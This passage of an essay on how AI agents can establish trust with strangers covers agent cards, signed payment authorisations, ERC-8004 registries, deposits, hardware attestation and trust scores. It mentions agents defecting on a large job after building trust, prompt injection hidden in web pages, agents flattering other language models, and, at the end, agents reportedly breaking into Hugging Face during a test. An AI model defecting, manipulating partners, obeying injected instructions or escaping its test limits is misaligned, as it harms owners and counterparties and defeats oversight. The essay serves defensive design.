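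| Constraint | Limits on what it can do | Removing the option | The limits may fail, and they make it less useful |

Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) relies mostly on what agents say about themselves. Each agent publishes an "AgentCard" that lists its identity and skills, and the protocol does not check whether the card is true. That may be enough inside a company that already knows whose agents it is using. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, adds a signed record of what the user authorised. A shop can then verify, for example, that a customer approved a purchase of up to $200, but not that the agent chose sensibly.

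*ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for agents that use the Ethereum blockchain, goes further. It is meant to let agents deal with strangers on tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis, with more security when more is at risk. As Hu and Rong describe it, one registry gives each agent a lasting identity, another collects ratings, and a third records checks on its work. Checkers may run the task again, with their own deposits at risk if they report falsely, or verify a cryptographic proof or a statement from secure hardware. The checks are optional, so they don't protect anyone who doesn't ask for them.

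The main threat to ratings is that agents can easily take new names. Hu and Rong cite Friedman and Resnick's 2001 argument that even an ideal reputation system needs plenty of honest feedback and identities that are hard to fake. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by cheating and then take a new name for free. If newcomers earn 2 less per job than established agents, the lower rate has to last at least six jobs for the lost earnings to exceed the gain from cheating. Honest newcomers also lose 12 over those six jobs.

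An agent can post collateral instead of building a long track record, but the deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating on the most tempting job. Hu and Rong warn of agents that build up trust on small jobs and then defect on a big one. If cheating on the big job would gain the agent 500, and others detect cheating 80% of the time, the deposit has to exceed 625, however well the small jobs went. Requiring large deposits also favours rich owners.

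The owner stands to lose the deposit, so it is evidence about the owner's expectations. As with warranties, an owner whose agent seldom fails can accept terms that would ruin an owner whose agent often fails. The agent itself may be indifferent to the money. In an attack called prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can also turn an agent against its owner, and the attacker has no deposit to lose. The risk of losing the deposit still gives the owner a reason to choose a model that resists such attacks.

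Secure hardware can attest to which model is running, although someone with physical access to the machine may be able to forge the attestation. Attestation is particularly useful for agents because it lets people judge an unfamiliar agent by earlier tests. If those tests used the same weights, instructions and tools, their results apply to the agent whatever name it uses. An agent that keeps its name but changes its model should therefore lose most of the trust it has earned. Hu and Rong recommend treating a major update as the start of a new probation.

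They also stress that proofs guarantee integrity but not alignment. An agent can prove that it followed its policy exactly even if the policy is harmful. Attestation therefore supplements testing, and every weakness of the tests remains.

Some designers want to combine the evidence into a score. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, gives each agent a number between 0 and 1 for its behaviour but reports separately whether anyone has verified the agent's identity, so a good score can't hide a lack of verification. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) argues against relying on any single score and proposes a profile with five dimensions, including authorization and the reliability of an agent's information. An agent that scores 0.95 for accuracy and 0.25 for staying within its authority has the same average as one that scores 0.6 for both, but it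 would be reckless to give the first one a bank password.

When the receiver is also an agent, it may misread good evidence. Hu and Rong note that language models tend to tell others what they want to hear, and that small nudges in a conversation can change their behaviour. A dishonest agent might therefore do better to flatter its partner than to fake a credential. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes a way for mutually suspicious agents to recompute the evidence about one another without a central authority. It cites an earlier warning against putting a language model in sole charge of security procedures. Ordinary software can check a signature or a deposit without being open to persuasion.

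Hu and Rong would require more evidence as the possible harm increases. An agent that only reads public information could rely on its own description and any credentials it has. One that makes small, reversible payments would need a signed authorisation and a small refundable bond. Actions with serious consequences would require proofs and enough collateral or insurance to cover the worst loss, and people would also have to supervise life-critical work.

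Limiting what an agent can do reduces its owner's need to know whether it is trustworthy. If an agent can spend only $50 a day, its owner can lose only $50 a day through its purchases. But such limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be taking a test.
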